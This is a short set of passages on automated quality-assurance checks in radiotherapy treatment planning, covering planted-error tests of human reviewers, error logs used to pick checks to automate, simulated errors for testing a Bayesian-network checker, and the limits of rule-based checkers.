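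Automatic checks can also help when people notice a problem but don't act, or miss it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans. In another part of the test, none of the physicists noticed that a scan had missing slices. A program could count the slices and stop the process if any were missing.

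A firm can use its own error records to decide which checks to automate. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* describes a clinic that logged 182 errors physicists had found over 37 days of checking treatment plans. The clinic gave priority to automating checks for errors that were frequent or could affect the patient's dose. Such a log leaves out errors the physicists missed, so planting known errors in some plans would help show what they overlook. Planted errors can also test the automatic checker. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* reports a test in which 5% of the plans contained simulated errors, because clinics had recorded too few real ones.

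The checker needs its own data, or one broken meter can cause errors in both machines. It can also raise false alarms, which someone has to deal with. Above all, a simple checker finds only errors that someone has defined in advance. It can detect that a margin is 3 millimetres instead of 5, but not that the patient would prefer a different treatment.
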